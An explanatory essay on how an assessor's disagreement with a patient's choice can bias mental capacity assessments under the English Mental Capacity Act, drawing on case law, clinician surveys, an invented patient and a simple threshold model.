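# Bias in mental capacity assessment when the assessor disagrees with the choice or would decide instead

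## What a capacity assessment decides and who carries it out

A mental capacity assessment is a judgement about whether a person can make a particular decision, such as whether to refuse an operation, sell a house or move into a care home. The assessor may be a doctor, a social worker, a care worker or a relative. If the person has capacity, their choice stands, even if everyone else dislikes it. If they lack capacity, someone else decides for them. Capacity is judged for one decision at one time, so a woman with dementia may have it for her weekly shopping but lack it for her investments.

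In an invented case, Mrs Pryce is an 82-year-old widow with mild dementia who lives alone. She has been in hospital for three weeks since she fell in her kitchen and broke a wrist. She wants to go home, but the ward team thinks she should enter a care home because she forgets her tablets, once left the gas on and will probably fall again. When the consultant raises these concerns, she agrees that she fell, but gets the day wrong. She says that carers can come in the mornings if they must, and that she would rather take her chances in her own kitchen than sit in somebody else's lounge. Because she refuses the team's plan, the consultant assesses whether she has the capacity to decide where to live. If he finds that she lacks it, he will also lead the decision about where she goes.

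### The test in English law

In England and Wales, section 1 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that Mrs Pryce has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it (the presumption of capacity). Nobody may treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise, or before trying all practicable steps to help her decide.

Under section 2, Mrs Pryce lacks capacity only if she is unable to make this decision, at the time it arises, because of an impairment of the mind or brain or a disturbance in how it functions. Her dementia is such an impairment, but it does not by itself show that she is unable to decide. The consultant cannot base his finding merely on her age, her appearance or a condition that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about her.

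What counts as inability is in section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which contains a functional test, that is, a test of how a person decides and not of what she decides. She is unable to make the decision if she cannot do even one of these things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain that information
- use or weigh it in the course of deciding
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

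The detailed rules of the test are fairly generous. It is enough if Mrs Pryce can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, and retaining the information for only a short while does not rule her out. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way or of not choosing at all, so she should understand that she may fall again at home and lie there for some time. Getting the day of her last fall wrong would not by itself make her fail any part of the test.

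The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so the consultant must think it more likely than not that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity. If he is evenly torn, she keeps the decision. This is a modest standard for taking a decision away from someone. An assessor who is 55 per cent sure that each of a hundred patients lacks capacity, and whose confidence is accurate, will find all hundred incapable and be wrong about 45 of them. A small bias can also change the result when the assessor is close to evenly torn. If a neutral reading of Mrs Pryce's answers would leave the consultant 48 per cent sure that she lacks capacity, and his dislike of her plan moves him to 52, she loses the decision.

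The duty to help her decide can matter as much as the test. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), a barristers' note on a real judgment, concerns another woman of 82, who had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down one side, and wanted to leave a nursing home for her rented bungalow. An independent psychiatrist and all the professionals involved thought she lacked capacity. Mr Justice Baker, sitting in the Court of Protection (which handles such disputes), heard her give evidence and found that the local authority had not proved that she lacked capacity. The professionals had given great weight to her 1,097 calls to an emergency lifeline between January and July 2011. The judge did not accept that calling because she wanted to talk to somebody at night showed that she was unable to decide where to live.

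He also found that the authority had never identified a complete package of support for her at home, and he was not satisfied that anyone had given her full details of what was possible. She should have been asked to choose between the nursing home and the bungalow with all practicable help. If the consultant asks Mrs Pryce to weigh a care home against living at home without support, he is testing her on the wrong question. This single judgment does not show how often professionals make this mistake, and the barristers describe the case as one of relatively few in which a court has rejected a professional consensus.

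### Unwise decisions

Because the protection of unwise decisions includes the word "merely", the consultant may consider Mrs Pryce's choice but may not conclude from it alone that she lacks capacity. Doubting or denying a person's capacity because of her choice is called the outcome approach, and the functional test exists largely to prevent this.

Some theorists think the line is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020) discusses a patient with severe depression who refuses electroconvulsive therapy. The treatment has helped her before and no other has worked, but she is now so frightened of it that she would rather die. Her reasoning is consistent with what she currently cares about most. The ethicists Charles Culver and Bernard Gert would nonetheless find her incapable, because most reasonable people would judge her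 choice irrational given the harm it may do her.

The usual reply uses the example of a different patient, who has been on dialysis for years, has no prospect of a transplant and wants to stop. People disagree deeply about how much suffering is too much. If the assessor goes by what most people would choose, the majority's values determine whether an unusual person may act on hers. The reply seems right for a case like Mrs Pryce's, since sensible people differ over how much added safety would justify losing a home. It does less to settle the case of the frightened patient, which remains uncomfortable on either view.

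### The four abilities in American practice

American clinicians generally use a slightly different list of abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum set out this list in a 1998 book, and most of it matches the English test.

| English statute | American practice | What the consultant would look for in Mrs Pryce |
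|---|---|---|
| Understand | Understanding | She can explain the risks of going home in her own words |
| Retain | No separate heading | She holds them in mind long enough to decide |
| No separate heading | Appreciation | She believes that the risks apply to her |
| Use or weigh | Reasoning | She sets the risks against what she values about home |
| Communicate | Expressing a choice | She can make her decision known |

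Appreciation is the main difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with an elderly woman whose feet are gangrenous. She can repeat that her surgeons want to amputate and think she may die otherwise, but she doesn't believe them and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. An English assessor would have to consider her disbelief under the criterion of understanding, or of using and weighing. The difficulty is telling her apart from, for instance, a Christian Scientist who rejects the doctors' account on religious grounds and has not lost touch with reality.

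Some writers also want the patient to be able to imagine what each possible future would feel like. Psychologists have found that most people are poor at this, so requiring it would disqualify much of the population. Theorists tend to leave "reasoning" vague for a similar reason. An assessor can check understanding fairly directly by having the patient repeat the facts back. Appreciation and reasoning require more interpretation, which leaves more room for the assessor's opinion of the choice to affect the result.

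All these abilities come in degrees, but the assessor must decide either that Mrs Pryce has capacity or that she lacks it, because either she or someone else must have the final say over where she lives.

### Who assesses, and what follows

According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the official guidance to the Act, the assessor is usually whoever is directly concerned with the person when the decision comes up. For example, a care worker judges whether a man can agree to a bath, and a district nurse judges whether he can consent to a new dressing. A doctor who proposes a treatment must assess the patient's capacity to consent to it. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a public guide by the mental health charity Mind, similarly says that friends and family can assess capacity for everyday decisions, and that a health professional may have to do so for harder ones.

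The person who assesses capacity is therefore often the one who would make or control the decision if the assessed person lacked capacity. Derbyshire County Council's *Mental Capacity Act Mental Capacity Assessments and Best Interests Decisions Practice Guidance* describes this as usual for both relatives and professionals. The *Care Planning Tool* from Care England, which represents care providers, likewise names the person who will act on the assessment as generally responsible for it.

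Under the Code, a psychiatrist or psychologist may advise, but the person who intends to act still makes the final decision about capacity. One of the Code's examples is close to Mrs Pryce's case. Mr Elliott, who is 87, breaks his leg, becomes confused and depressed in hospital, and says he wants to go home. The staff doubt that he can weigh the risks, so they refer him to a specialist in old age psychiatry and use the specialist's opinion to help with their own assessment. Some procedures separate the assessor from the person who intends to act, but the ordinary rule combines the two roles. There is a practical case for this, because care staff face questions of capacity many times a day, even over routine care such as baths, and cannot call in a psychiatrist each time.

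If the consultant finds that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity, the next step is a best interests decision, made for her on the basis of her welfare and wishes. Section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires him to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and the views of those who care for her, and to involve her as far as he reasonably can. Her wish to go home still counts, but only as one consideration in a decision that someone else makes.

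Section 5 then protects him when he acts, provided he has taken reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity and reasonably believes that she does and that the act is in her best interests. He is no more liable for the act than if she had had capacity and consented. His beliefs need not be correct, but he remains liable for negligence. Hawkins and Charland note that clinicians' findings typically carry legal authority unless someone challenges them in court. They also describe a common arrangement in which a surrogate, usually a relative, makes the decision, so the doctor who finds that a patient lacks capacity does not formally gain the power to decide for her.

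A care home placement may also deprive a person of her liberty, which needs separate legal authority. The UK Supreme Court changed the definition of deprivation of liberty on 2 June 2026, with immediate effect (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to the definition of deprivation of liberty*, 2026). Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026) explains that a person who lacks capacity may now give valid consent to her care arrangements by showing she is content with them. Mrs Pryce would be very unlikely to qualify if she went on asking to go home. The ruling did not change the capacity test. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, confirms in its *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that the Act's requirements are the same as before.

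### Two ways to be wrong

The consultant can wrongly find that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity, or he can treat her as capable when she is not. Hawkins and Charland call both errors moral failures. A false finding of incapacity deprives her of the power to direct her own life, and a missed incapacity leaves her without protection from a choice she could not really make.

If the assessor gets it wrong, the woman being assessed bears most of the harm. She may spend her last years in a place she never chose because she was wrongly found to lack capacity, or lie injured on the kitchen floor because the assessor missed that she didn't understand a risk. Other people can also be harmed, such as the neighbours if she leaves the gas on again.

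Wrongly finding that a person has capacity is easier to notice than wrongly finding that she lacks it. If she goes home and has a bad fall, people will ask who let her go. If she is safe but unhappy in a care home, the mistake stays hidden because nobody sees how she would have managed in her own house. Even a fall is weak evidence of a mistake, since people with full capacity also take risks and get hurt. Assessors therefore get poor feedback on their errors, and most of it concerns people they found to have capacity.

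### Justified doubt, bias and conflict of interest

A strange choice can be a good reason to ask questions. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* says that further investigation may be justified when someone repeatedly makes unwise decisions that expose them to significant risk of harm or exploitation, or makes a single decision that is obviously irrational or out of character. Neither is proof that the person lacks capacity. If Mrs Pryce had been telling her family for years that she wanted to move into a home, and had picked one out, a sudden refusal would be worth asking about. She might have a good reason, or she might have forgotten the whole plan. The assessor's doubt about her capacity is justified as long as her answers can remove it.

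Disagreement is biasing an assessment if the person's choice still counts against her after she has answered the assessor's questions. One way to look for this bias is to keep the answers the same and change the choice. For example, Mrs Pryce might give the same account of her fall, with the same wrong day and the same lack of interest in her tablets, but agree to the care home. If the consultant would have accepted that decision without hesitation, her answers were probably not the reason she failed the assessment. The comparison is imperfect because going home is more physically dangerous, and some people think a dangerous choice should require more ability, but it makes the suspicion of bias testable.

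Mr Justice Baker wrote in the judgment on the woman in the bungalow that professionals "may feel drawn towards an outcome that is more protective of the adult" and so fail to assess capacity with detachment. He included judges in the warning, and added that sympathy for a person's wish to go home could mislead a court in the opposite direction.

A conflict of interest comes from the assessor's position and exists even when he judges fairly. The consultant has one because his finding determines whether he or Mrs Pryce controls the decision. He may also have an interest in finding that she has capacity and can leave tomorrow, if the ward is short of beds and a care home place will take six weeks to arrange. An assessor with nothing to gain can still be biased. A psychiatrist from another hospital, for example, may believe that no woman of 82 with dementia should live alone with a gas cooker.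 Replacing the consultant with that psychiatrist would remove the conflict of interest but might make the bias worse.

In practice, one person can do all of this. The Code gives the example of Cyril, an elderly man with early dementia who spends nearly £300 on fresh fish from a door-to-door salesman, far more than he would once have spent. His daughter is understandably worried. She makes further enquiries and finds that he has overpaid his cleaner and cannot account for some payments from his savings. She then decides it is time to use the power of attorney he gave her earlier, and takes control of his chequebook. She may well be right at every step, but she raised the doubt, investigated it, settled it and took over the money, and nobody else in the example checks her conclusion.

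## Who gets assessed: disagreement as the trigger

An assessment starts only when somebody doubts the person's capacity. Cyril's daughter began to doubt his when he spent nearly £300 on fish, but she might not have if he had put the money towards her new kitchen. There is a fair amount of evidence that professionals, too, raise doubts mainly when the person turns down what they recommend. This would cause bias even if the test itself were fair, because only people who disagree would have to pass it.

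### Refusal as the usual trigger

A House of Lords committee reviewed the Mental Capacity Act and reported in March 2014, after reading more than 200 written submissions and hearing dozens of witnesses. Its chairman, Lord Hardie, later told the Lords that in healthcare, refusing treatment often triggered an assessment (Hansard, 2015). The committee found this "particularly disconcerting" because patients who lack capacity but go along with treatment never get the Act's protection.

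Suppose Mrs Pryce had nodded when the consultant suggested a care home. The ward might have booked a room that afternoon without checking that she understood she was giving up her house. If she hadn't understood, she would have needed a best interests decision, but her nod would have made one seem unnecessary.

Bartlett (2014), a law professor who was the committee's specialist adviser, gives a slightly wider list of triggers in *Good Act, Poor Implementation*. He reports that assessments seemed to follow a perceived risk or an unusual event, such as the person becoming unruly or violent.

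Some refusals prompt no assessment. Lord Hardie described vulnerable adults who had disengaged from services and whom professionals then left at risk, citing the presumption of capacity as if it stopped them from intervening. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The House of Lords Report 2* quotes the committee's conclusion that some professionals had deliberately misused the presumption to avoid taking responsibility. So refusal alone may not be the trigger. A choice that makes trouble for professionals tends to raise doubts about capacity, but they may not question one that saves them work.

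All this evidence comes from people who chose to submit it, and people with a complaint have more reason to do so. It is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs.

Hospital research points the same way, though too little of it counts refusals. Ranjith and Hotopf (2004), in *‘Refusing treatment—please see’*, reviewed all 35 capacity referrals that one teaching hospital's liaison psychiatry service (psychiatrists who see patients on the general wards) received in a year. The title reads like a ward doctor's referral note. Thirty-five is very few for a teaching hospital, which must admit thousands of patients a year. Ward doctors presumably settled many other cases themselves, and they must have referred only a small fraction of the patients whose capacity was in doubt.

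In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009) cite that study when they say that busy clinicians often presume capacity unless the patient refuses treatment or shows obvious signs of cognitive failure or mental disorder. They add that this may be the best policy available, because it is hard to assess someone's capacity for a choice they have not yet faced.

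In *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026) say that clinicians have a clinical, ethical and legal responsibility to assess capacity and record the result when a patient refuses recommended investigations. Their project checked whether staff had done this for psychiatric patients who declined routine admission tests, such as an electrocardiogram. It did not cover patients who accepted the tests, even if they were confused.

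The largest set of records comes from south London. Brown, Tulloch and colleagues (2013), in *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, searched the electronic notes of 17,744 psychiatric admissions between 2006 and 2010 for any mention of a capacity assessment. They found one in 1,732 admissions, or 9.8 per cent. The rate was about 14 per cent among patients whom the hospital had detained under the main civil sections of the Mental Health Act, and about 4 per cent among those who stayed voluntarily. (The rows of that table fall 300 assessments short of the total. Even if all 300 belonged to voluntary patients, their rate would only rise to 7 per cent.)

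This would be expected if resistance prompts assessment, since many detained patients have resisted admission or tried to leave. But they also tend to be more severely ill, and the law requires a judgement about their capacity before some treatments. Staff also assessed about a quarter of patients over 75 but only 7 per cent of those aged 36 to 45, which may reflect dementia, assumptions about old people, or both. Only 14.7 per cent of the recorded assessments explicitly used the Act's criteria, so the notes rarely show whether staff had a good reason to doubt a patient's capacity.

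### Doctors who would treat despite a refusal

A doctor who thinks a refusal is a mistake may also be tempted to treat the patient anyway. Čekanauskaitė, Lukošienė and colleagues (*Confronting Patients’ Refusal to Undergo Treatment*, 2025) asked 393 doctors in Lithuanian public hospitals what they would do in four hypothetical cases. Lithuanian law forbids treating competent patients against their will, and doctors who do so can lose their licence or face prosecution.

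In every case, the doctors who would treat anyway most often gave the reason that the patient was not competent to decide. The last column below shows how many of all 393 doctors would both override the patient and give that reason, calculated by multiplying the two results.

| Patient | Would treat anyway | Would treat anyway and cite incompetence |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 85, poor, alone and bereaved, refuses surgery for gangrenous appendicitis because he sees no point in living | 64% | 35% |
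| Restless man of 52 with perforated appendicitis won't listen to staff and says he will have the operation abroad | 73% | 59% |
| Woman of 35 with aggressive breast cancer refuses surgery and chemotherapy after full information and counselling | 30% | 12% |
| Jehovah's Witness of 26 needs urgent bowel surgery and refuses blood transfusions | 53% | 23% |

A careful doctor would have reason to ask about the first two men's capacity. The old man may be depressed, and the restless man may not have understood that his appendix has burst. The woman with breast cancer gives less reason for doubt. She has had the facts and counselling, the case mentions no mental disorder, and she refuses treatment because she wants no interventions on her body. Yet 48 doctors would treat her against her will because they consider her incompetent, apparently on the basis of her refusal alone.

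Still, this is a survey of intended treatment and contains no capacity findings. Doctors who had already decided to operate may have called the patient incompetent because that was the most respectable justification available. Čekanauskaitė and colleagues did not include versions in which the same four patients accepted treatment, so the survey can't show how many of them the doctors would have thought incompetent if they had agreed. The doctors were also volunteers, who may differ from their colleagues.

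Older doctors were more willing to override refusals. In the old man's case, 79 per cent of doctors aged 44 and over would have operated, compared with 50 per cent of younger doctors. Doctors who had met refusals before seemed more willing to respect them, but that difference disappeared once the researchers took age and other characteristics into account.

### Incapacity that nobody notices

Clinicians miss a lot of incapacity, as we would expect if they worry mostly about patients who refuse treatment and pay less attention to the others. The main source is a 2011 review by Sessums and colleagues that pooled earlier studies. According to Fogal and Schwan in *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, the review estimated that 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults, 26 per cent of medical inpatients and 44 per cent of nursing home residents lack capacity. Lepping adds in *Capacity issues at the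 front door* that doctors recognised only 42 per cent of the patients who lacked capacity, but were usually correct when they judged that a patient lacked it.

Judging by these figures, doctors' usual mistake is to miss incapacity, which is evidence against the view that they are generally too quick to find it. They could still be too quick to find it in patients who disagree with them. Doctors could overlook hundreds of compliant patients who lack capacity while wrongly finding incapacity in only a handful of patients, nearly all of whom could be people who had disagreed with them.

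Fassassi and colleagues examined how accurately clinicians judge capacity, using 195 patients admitted to a medical ward in Lausanne over three months in 2007. Thirty-eight obviously lacked capacity because they were unconscious, could not communicate or could not recall their name or date of birth. A senior psychiatrist interviewed the other 157 and judged that 14 of them also lacked capacity. Separately, a researcher asked the junior doctor, nurse and senior doctor responsible for each patient to answer yes or no on whether the patient had capacity.

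The junior doctors spotted 5 of the 14 patients who lacked capacity, the nurses 7 and the senior doctors 8. These clinicians were answering a direct question about each patient, so they can't have missed cases because they forgot to consider capacity. Some incapacity is hard to see. One woman scored 29 out of 30 on a standard memory and thinking test, but the psychiatrist found that she was refusing investigation of a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs. Another 16 patients scored badly on the same test but had capacity.

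The Lausanne figures are also a reason for some caution about the claim that doctors are usually right when they find incapacity. The senior doctors judged that about 5 of the 143 patients with capacity lacked it, an error rate of only 3.5 per cent. But outside the obvious cases they found incapacity in only about 13 patients, so roughly 5 of those 13 findings were false. Including the 38 obvious cases raises the total to 46 correct findings out of 51. Because nobody could misjudge the unconscious patients, a doctor can have an excellent overall record despite doing rather poorly in the cases that people would argue about.

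The numbers are small, and the psychiatrist's own judgement was the only standard of truth. The study also left out people who refused to take part, which matters here because they may resemble people who refuse treatment.

The neglect of compliant patients is easier to see in psychiatry. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in the same London trust, which found that a quarter of all psychiatric inpatients were there voluntarily and lacked capacity to decide on their treatment. Voluntary patients made up about 60 per cent of admissions, so roughly two in five of them would have lacked capacity. Staff recorded an assessment for well under one in ten.

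In the London records, the share of admissions with an assessment rose from 5 per cent in the first month to over 17 per cent in the last, while the proportion of assessed patients found to lack capacity fell by about 0.4 percentage points a month. One plausible explanation is that staff at first assessed only the most worrying patients and later also assessed people who were less likely to lack capacity.

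### An invented example with 1,000 patients

A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a hospital offers each of 1,000 patients a treatment, and 260 of them lack capacity, the same 26 per cent as in the pooled research. One hundred patients refuse, of whom 40 lack capacity. The other 900 accept, of whom 220 lack capacity. The hospital's capacity test is right 90 per cent of the time, both for people who have capacity and for people who lack it.

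If the hospital tests only the refusers, it identifies 36 of the 40 who lack capacity, but wrongly judges that 6 of the 60 who have capacity lack it. It misses all 220 accepters who lack capacity. If the hospital tests everyone, it identifies 198 of those 220, but also wrongly judges that 68 of the 680 accepters who have capacity lack it.

| | Test refusers only | Test everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable refusers found | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
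| Incapable accepters found | 0 of 220 | 198 of 220 |
| False findings among capable refusers | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| False findings among capable accepters | 0 of 680 | 68 of 680 |

Testing only refusers produces far fewer false findings of incapacity, 6 instead of 74. Assessing every patient for the sake of fairness means accepting the other 68. But all six fall on people who disagreed with their doctors. A patient with capacity who refuses has a one in ten chance of losing the right to decide, while one who accepts has none. The test is equally accurate for both groups, so this inequality comes entirely from the choice of whom to test.

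The harm also differs between the two groups. A capable woman who accepts an operation and then fails the test will probably still have it, since whoever decides in her best interests will see that she wanted it and her doctors advise it. She suffers an indignity and perhaps a delay. But if she refuses the operation and then fails, she may be given one she was entitled to turn down. Six errors among women who refuse could easily matter more than 68 among women who accept.

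A real hospital would probably make more false findings of incapacity among refusers, because the example assumes that the refusal does not affect how the assessor judges the answers. He might demand more ability because the refusal is dangerous, or take the refusal as a sign that the patient lacks insight into her illness. Either could raise his error rate for capable refusers. If it rose to 20 per cent, he would make 12 false findings instead of 6.

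Repeating the test has a similar effect. Suppose the staff reassess a refuser every week until she agrees or fails, but don't reassess a patient who agrees the first time. If each test has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, a woman who has capacity and keeps refusing has a 27 per cent chance of failing within three tests. That would be about 16 of the 60.

### Whether it is fair to question only refusals

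Some medical ethicists defend doctors who question a patient's capacity when she refuses treatment but not when she accepts it. They appeal to two motives that most people would praise. Doctors should care how their patients fare, so a refusal that may harm a patient should worry them. People also naturally want to understand why someone disagrees with them, and one possible explanation is that the other person has not understood the situation. These ethicists argue that the two motives together justify looking into the capacity of patients who disagree, especially if the doctor works through a set series of questions. On this view, the double standard need not be paternalistic.

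The example gives the argument from welfare some support, because 40 per cent of the refusers lack capacity, against 24 per cent of the accepters, which makes refusal mild evidence of incapacity. But these figures are invented, and neither the London nor the Lausanne study measured the two groups separately. If refusers lacked capacity at the same 26 per cent rate as everyone else, refusal would not be evidence of incapacity.

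The defence could still hold, because it can rest on what is at stake for the patient. A doctor who recommends a treatment presumably thinks it will help. A patient who lacks capacity will get that treatment anyway if she accepts it, but if she refuses, she will go without it because of a choice she could not really make. Finding the 198 accepters who lack capacity would require 900 extra assessments and often would not change their treatment.

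Assessing capacity only when a patient disagrees relies heavily on the recommendation being right. This works well for antibiotics, but it is much less convincing when the recommendation is a care home or a major operation with doubtful benefits. Someone who agrees without question to a move she has dreaded all her life needs protection as much as someone who refuses a good treatment because she is confused. Bartlett reports that care staff sometimes presumed that people had capacity to agree to substandard care, particularly where the agreement saved the provider money.

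Wanting to understand a disagreement is a good reason for a conversation, but a weaker reason for a formal test that can take the decision away. If Mrs Pryce says she would rather take her chances at home, the consultant can ask what she thinks would happen if she fell at night, and can tell her about alarms and visiting carers. Suppose that in the invented hospital such conversations satisfy the doctors that half of the 60 capable refusers have capacity, so those 30 are never tested. The doctors would then wrongly find that 3 capable people lack capacity instead of 6, and could still test all 40 refusers who do lack it.

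Critics of the defence reply that it brings back the outcome approach. Defenders can answer that the choice only decides who gets a closer look and that the functional test still settles the result. That distinction is fair, and it holds in the example, where the patient's choice plays no part in the test. But the six false findings are still all about refusers, because the choice determines who is tested and therefore who risks a wrong result.

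The critics also worry that the policy will hide bad communication, because a doctor who has explained a treatment poorly may find it easier to question the patient's capacity than his own explanation. The Lithuanian survey gives this worry some support. When Čekanauskaitė and colleagues asked the doctors why patients refuse treatment, the most common answer, given by 63 per cent, was that patients had too little information or had not understood it. If the doctors are right, the obvious response to a refusal is to explain again, which the English duty to help people decide requires in any case.

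The defenders seem right that a doctor should respond to a worrying refusal and need not respond in the same way to every acceptance. But the critics have the stronger argument once the response becomes a formal assessment, unless the doctor could give a reason for doubt that would apply equally if the patient had agreed.

### Triggers that do not depend on the choice

A hospital could look for signs of confusion and decisions with serious consequences, and assess those patients whether they accept or refuse what is recommended. It would then avoid both testing only refusers and testing everyone. Mrs Pryce would still qualify, because she has dementia and the decision concerns the rest of her life. The consultant would have had the same reason to assess her if she had agreed to the care home.

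Hansard also records Baroness Finlay, who had taught doctors about the Act, describing a risk-averse culture in the NHS that makes nurses and social workers afraid to assess capacity in case someone later challenges their decision. This fear makes it easier to put the assessment off or leave it to a colleague. Assessment is harder to avoid when a person refuses than when they agree, which might explain part of the double standard without anyone intending it.

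The Lausanne study suggests that disagreement among staff could be a fairly low-effort trigger for assessment. The nurse, the junior doctor and the senior doctor disagreed about the capacity of 22 of the 157 patients, and the psychiatrist found that 11 of those 22 lacked it. Sending only those 22 to her would have picked up 11 of the 14 patients whose incapacity was not obvious. Staff would need to give their opinions separately for every patient, including those who go along with what staff recommend. A result based on 14 people could also look quite different in another hospital. For Mrs Pryce, using this trigger would mean asking three members of the ward team what they thought of her capacity before any of them knew whether she wanted to go home.

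## How much ability is demanded: the assessor's values and the risk of the choice

Suppose the consultant explains the options to Mrs Pryce in plain words, gives her time, and notes what she gets right and wrong. A colleague who sits in agrees with every note. The two doctors can still reach opposite findings, because the functional test lists what a person must be able to do but sets no standard for how well she must do it. If the consultant demands more of her because he thinks going home is dangerous, his opinion of her choice can decide the result even though he has measured her ability correctly.

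Ethicists call a standard risk-sensitive if it requires more ability, or stronger evidence of it, when the choice is more dangerous. Many defend such standards, so an assessor who uses one is not necessarily biased. But the assessor is usually also the person who judges how dangerous the choice is.

### A simple model

Let *a* be Mrs Pryce's ability to make this decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *r* be the harm that the assessor sees in her choice, on the same scale. She passes if *a* is at least the required level *t*, where

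*t* = 0.5 + 0.3*r*

The numbers are invented. A harmless choice requires an ability of 0.5 and the most harmful choice requires 0.8.

Suppose both doctors put Mrs Pryce's ability at 0.6. The colleague has known plenty of frail people who managed at home with an alarm and a morning carer, so he puts *r* at 0.2. That makes his required level 0.56, and he concludes that she has capacity. The consultant has seen what happens to people who lie on a kitchen floor all night, so he puts *r* at 0.8. That makes his required level 0.74, and he concludes that she lacks capacity.

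At an ability of 0.6, Mrs Pryce passes with any assessor who puts *r* at one third or less. Every assessor would fail someone with an ability below 0.5 and pass someone at 0.8 or above. The assessor's view of the harm matters only for people between those levels, whose capacity is most likely to be in dispute. How much it matters depends on the 0.3. If that figure were 0.1, the required level could not exceed 0.6, and Mrs Pryce would pass with both doctors.

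If she agreed to the care home, the consultant might put the harm at 0.1. The required level would drop to 0.53, and she would pass with the same answers. She would therefore have the capacity to agree with him but not to disagree. Real assessors may behave this way. *Value-impregnated factual claims may undermine medical decision-making* (Lynøe, Helgesson and Juth, 2018) cites research by Sjöstrand and colleagues in which psychiatrists tended to judge patients competent when they accepted the suggested treatment and incompetent when they didn't. The consultant may be applying one rule to everybody, but that rule uses his own estimate of the harm.

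### How liaison psychiatrists set the level

For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 senior liaison psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand about the 73 capacity cases they had found hardest to judge. Several described something very like the model, talking about "setting the bar" or "shifting" the threshold, and one called it a sliding scale.

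In one case, one assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then worked out that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and after that a different assessor, the psychiatrist, found that she had capacity. Staff had also made her mealtimes more flexible, which may have helped her think, but the lower risk seems to have mattered as well. In the model's terms, *r* fell, which lowered the required level of ability. This change in *r* is highly defensible because it came from new facts.

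A required level of ability that depends on who is on duty is harder to defend. One psychiatrist admitted having "a much lower threshold for saying somebody's capable than many of my colleagues", and attributed this to valuing autonomy more than they did. Interviewees also thought doctors were more inclined than social workers to find incapacity in borderline cases, perhaps because doctors can picture untreated illness more vividly.

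Some of the psychiatrists were uneasy about sliding scales. They worried that a patient with cognitive impairment who makes a risky choice ends up having to prove her capacity, when the presumption of capacity requires the assessor to prove she lacks it. Others said that a higher risk called for more evidence of ability, not more ability. The psychiatrists broadly agreed that a riskier decision deserves a more thorough assessment.

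The interviewees are experienced and described cases they chose themselves, several of them frankly against their own interest. The interviews are good evidence that assessors require different levels of ability, but not of how often this changes a finding.

### Assisted dying as a test case

Two assessors who disagree about Mrs Pryce may only disagree about how likely she is to fall. When a dying patient asks for help to end her life, assessors agree that she will die if she gets it, but disagree about whether her death is a harm. An assessor who thinks assisted suicide is always wrong might put *r* at 1, which makes the required level 0.8. One who sees it as a merciful end to an illness that will kill her anyway might put *r* at 0.2, which makes the required level 0.56.

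In 1997, researchers sent a questionnaire about this to 456 board-certified forensic psychiatrists in the United States, and 290 replied. Their specialty includes judging people's capacity for legal purposes. Three quarters of those who replied had assessed a patient whose refusal of treatment would have been fatal. Two thirds thought it could be ethical for a doctor to prescribe a lethal drug to a patient who wants to use it.

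The researchers then compared the standards the psychiatrists wanted, leaving out 70 who thought it unethical for a psychiatrist to take part in judging competence at all.

| Proposed safeguard | All who answered | Those who thought assisted suicide never acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A very stringent standard of competence, even if it excludes some competent people | 78% | Wanted higher standards than the others |
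| At least two independent examiners | 73% | Wanted more examiners than the others |
| A finding of incompetence for anyone with major depression | 58% | More likely to disqualify patients with mood disorders |

The model predicts this pattern if opponents of assisted suicide see more harm in it. But opponents were under a fifth of the psychiatrists left in the comparison. Even if all of them wanted the very stringent standard, more than two thirds of the others must have wanted it too. So most psychiatrists who could accept assisted suicide still thought it was dangerous enough to need a stringent standard.

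The connection could also run the other way, with a psychiatrist's view of capacity explaining her moral view. She may oppose assisted suicide because she has spent thirty years watching depression distort people's judgement. Psychiatrists also have a reason other than bias to want more examiners. In an earlier survey of psychiatrists in Oregon, only 6 per cent were very confident that they could tell from a single consultation whether a mental disorder was impairing the judgement of a patient requesting assisted suicide, and 51 per cent were not at all confident.

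An elaborate procedure can have the same effect as requiring more ability. In the 1997 survey, 44 per cent of respondents wanted a judge to review the finding. A patient with a few weeks to live may be too ill to see two examiners and then wait for a court. The researchers pointed out that some patients might get or take the drug earlier than they otherwise would, while they were still strong enough to complete the process. A capable patient could therefore lose the choice, or some of her remaining life, even though no one had found that she lacked capacity.

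### Swiss doctors and their values

Switzerland is a useful place to study the question. *Physicians' experiences with end-of-life decision-making* explains that Swiss law allows people to assist a suicide if the person who asks has capacity and the helper is not acting out of self-interest.

Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno (2015), in *Physicians’ personal values in determining medical decision-making capacity*, asked whether Swiss doctors' general values predicted their use of risk-sensitive standards. Doctors were more likely to demand more ability for riskier interventions if they scored relatively high on achievement, control over resources, protecting their public image ("face"), or not upsetting other people. They were more likely to use the same standard whatever the consequences if they put a lot of weight on pleasure, obeying rules, or justice and equality for everyone.

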